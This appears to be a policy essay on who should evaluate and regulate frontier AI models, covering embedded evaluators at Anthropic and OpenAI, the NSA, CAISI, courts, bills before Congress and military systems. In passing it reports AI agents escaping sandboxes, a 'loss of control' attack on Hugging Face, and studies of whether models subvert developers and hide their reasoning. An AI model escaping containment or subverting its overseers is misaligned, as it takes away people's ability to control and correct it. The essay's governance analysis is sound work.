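Developers have to make many of the decisions because nobody else can watch a system every minute, but they are not independent. In 2024 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, warned that companies without hard constraints can easily convince themselves to cut safety work short to keep up with competitors, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. OpenAI's staff had the access and the power to stop the ExploitGym tests in June 2026 but let them continue.

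The NSA probably understands hacking better than any other candidate, but it has its own interest in the subject because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. For years it exploited a flaw in Windows and kept the flaw secret. After someone stole and published its tool for doing this, the makers of WannaCry used the tool to spread their program. An agency with this history might prefer to keep a dangerous model for its own use. However, the NSA reportedly pressed for restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, so its interests don't always lead it to favor approval.

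CAISI's skills extend beyond hacking. A civilian regulator could have the kind of power that the CDC used at Fort Detrick, but CAISI can't currently compel anyone. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn also argues, in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that CAISI's purpose has become less clear as companies hire their own evaluators.

Military testers know the conditions in which a weapon will be used, and Congress gave their central office some independence from the armed services. But they mostly advise, and the Pentagon has cut the office's staff by about half. They have no particular reason to examine a commercial model before the armed forces want it.

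Courts are the most independent and can make a company produce evidence. In November California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's attorney general called it one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state could use the lawsuit to obtain the kind of internal records that Anthropic did not release to Representative Casar. But courts usually act after the harm, and judges depend on experts to explain the evidence.

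Legislators can hold hearings and change the law, but they can't approve individual models quickly. They also compete for control of the subject. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that this summer's main House package on AI would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its authors split it into eleven.

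### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators used to test models mostly from outside. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

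Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval to publish, though Anthropic can still redact their reports.

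Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. More fundamentally, a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, and the agency they work for can punish the bank.

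In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour developers want. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, ITPro reports.

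Apollo has published the most detail. Six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Under the terms that the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can check.

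The rules about employees are stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them and isn't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

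These limits might deter employees who fear for their jobs from reporting containment problems. If an engineer wanted to tell Apollo that colleagues had dismissed an alarm, as OpenAI's staff did in June, the company would hear about the conversation before it properly began and could then decline to confirm what the engineer said.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. The company acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). After a delay of a few months, a report could describe a model OpenAI has already replaced.

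OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Some restrictions are reasonable, since every additional person with deep access gives thieves another way to reach a model's weights. But that risk doesn't justify controlling which employees an assessor may talk to about a dismissed alarm.

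### Access against independence

An evaluator who works inside a company sees more than an outside one but depends on the company for access. Suppose embedded evaluators would notice 80% of serious faults but report only half of those, because they want to keep their access. The public would learn of 40%. Outside evaluators might notice 30% and report them all. The embedded evaluators would be more useful as long as they reported more than 37.5% of the faults they noticed (30 divided by 80).

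Outside reviewers' freedom to publish their findings matters as much as their access to the system. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. Evaluators can also tell readers what a report leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

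METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes one reason to please developers, but a group whose reputation depends on inside access to frontier companies still has something to lose if a company shuts it out. Few people have the skill to do this work, and many of them could earn far more at the companies they judge.

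Giving evaluators power can also reduce their access to information. If an evaluator could shut down a project, its engineers would have a stronger reason to hide mistakes. American aviation deals with a similar problem by letting pilots report their own errors confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can. NASA still passes on reports of accidents and crimes. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could likewise keep most of what employees tell them confidential but be required to inform a regulator at once about an escape or a serious attempt to hide one.

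Choosing and paying the evaluator differently would also help. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true levels were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

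Random assignment wouldn't work as well for AI, because an assessment of a frontier model is much harder to check than a smoke reading. Few groups could do such an assessment, and a new team would need weeks to learn a company's systems. But a central fund would be practical now. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because AI safety claims currently depend on companies' own tests or on outsiders the companies chose.

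The administration's voluntary accord with AI companies doesn't solve this problem, because each company arranges its own review. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also said they aim to have a committee of their own board review their compliance by the end of January.

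### Can outsiders keep secrets and keep pace?

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, has a separate proposal for the NSA's secret reviews. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, work mainly for a government sponsor. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

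The usual objection is that outsiders can't handle secrets or work fast enough. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that independent testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His argument has some merit for small non-profit groups such as METR, which had to use unreliable AI agents for much of its reading after the Hugging Face attack.

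The Federation answers that the research centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, so the extra time and cost would be manageable. Limits on their outside work also keep them from depending on AI developers for money. This answer is good for commercial models but much weaker for the Pentagon's own systems, because the centres would be judging the department that pays them.

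Another way to handle secrets could be to have an outside agency with cleared staff inspect the programme, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board does in the United States. Congress created this small civilian agency in 1988 to examine the safety of the plants and laboratories that make nuclear weapons. The Secretary of Energy must respond publicly to the board's recommendations, but the board can't order a plant to close.

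Speed is the harder problem, and it affects everyone in the table except the developer. A judge can't study each version of a model for months if a new one appears every few weeks. The practical answer is to study in depth the things that change slowly, such as the sandbox, the shutdown controls and the staff's emergency procedures, and to run faster checks on each new model. This would still leave gaps in the science, which licensing auditors won't fill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a response to OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, warns that third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks rely on methods that don't yet exist.

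### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Gottheimer's narrower American AI Security Act would make the NSA the judge. None of these proposals has become law.

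| Proposal | Who would judge | On what evidence | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Independent organisations, with a Commerce regulator above them | Reviews of how developers manage severe risks | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations, with Commerce giving approval | The organisations' evaluations | No release without approval |
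| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Their own tests before internal or external use | Government can block release, order an emergency halt and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | The model, its training and the developer's safety tests | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

The FRONTIER Act would change the least about who judges. As introduced in July, it would let a new under secretary license the independent organisations. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A June draft would have made large developers hire their own licensed verifiers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. If the final law works that way, it will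 have the same weakness as Gujarat's old audits. Licensing would help only if the regulator checked some of the verifiers' work and withdrew licences from careless ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has a much clearer veto, but Hashim and colleagues describe its approval requirement as applying to release. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI used that model only internally.

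The SAFE AI Act draft, from two Democrats and a Republican, would do best on access and power because its evaluators would work for the government inside the companies and test models before internal use. They would have the kind of access METR has without depending on the company's goodwill. The draft would also make developers more answerable by holding them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, in the middle of 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The emergency power would begin almost at once.

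The draft also relies heavily on CAISI, which it would allow to limit how fast companies' models improve. The centre is far too small for that. Moving evaluators onto the government's payroll also wouldn't make them independent of the administration, whose officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its reports. Congress would need to protect the evaluators' right to publish and give them enough money to compete with the companies for staff.

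Gottheimer's bill deals with delay more directly. The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with a possible 30 more, and a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline. This stops an agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. But an overworked agency would also approve models by default, probably when many powerful ones were arriving together.

None of these proposals clearly requires anyone to check a sandbox before a dangerous test begins. Anthropic's Dario Amodei came closer on 30 November, when he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would instead bring high-risk systems to isolated government facilities for testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's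 *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The government would then control both the sandbox and the test, but it would have to build a better sandbox than the ones OpenAI's agents escaped.

States would remain a second set of judges. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped them from imposing some new duties on developers, but under Trahan's November summary they could keep more protective laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). State laws would give the public some protection if a federal reviewer were too lenient, though a state would find it hard to examine a classified system.

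### Military systems and other countries

Neither Hashim and colleagues nor Jacobs' office describes any power over systems that the Pentagon builds for itself. The three main proposals target companies that develop frontier models, so they might cover a commercial model before the naval base bought it, but probably not the network-defence agent that the base's engineers made from it. Military testers would remain responsible for the agent, and the cyber exemption would still exclude it from the senior review.

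Congress could close that gap by copying the rule that let the CDC act at Fort Detrick. It could list a few kinds of experiment, such as tests of agents that copy themselves to other machines, and require every laboratory, whoever owns it, to register before running one. Civilian inspectors with security clearances would check the sandbox and the shutdown controls, but wouldn't judge whether the armed forces needed the system. The Pentagon would probably object that inspections could delay urgent work. A short deadline for inspections would partly answer that objection, as would a waiver that the Secretary had to sign and report to Congress.

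A national assessor can't stop another country's AI system. On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law.

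Principles could help governments agree on what counts as an incident and whom to call about one, but they don't settle who would do the independent checks. Military systems would be the hardest to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material in many countries, but the recognised nuclear powers don't let it inspect their weapons programmes. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another member's sites, including military ones, but no member has done so since the treaty took effect in 1997. AI inspectors would also have more trouble knowing what to look for, because a model's weights fit on a few disks and the same data centre can run a customer service agent or a weapon.
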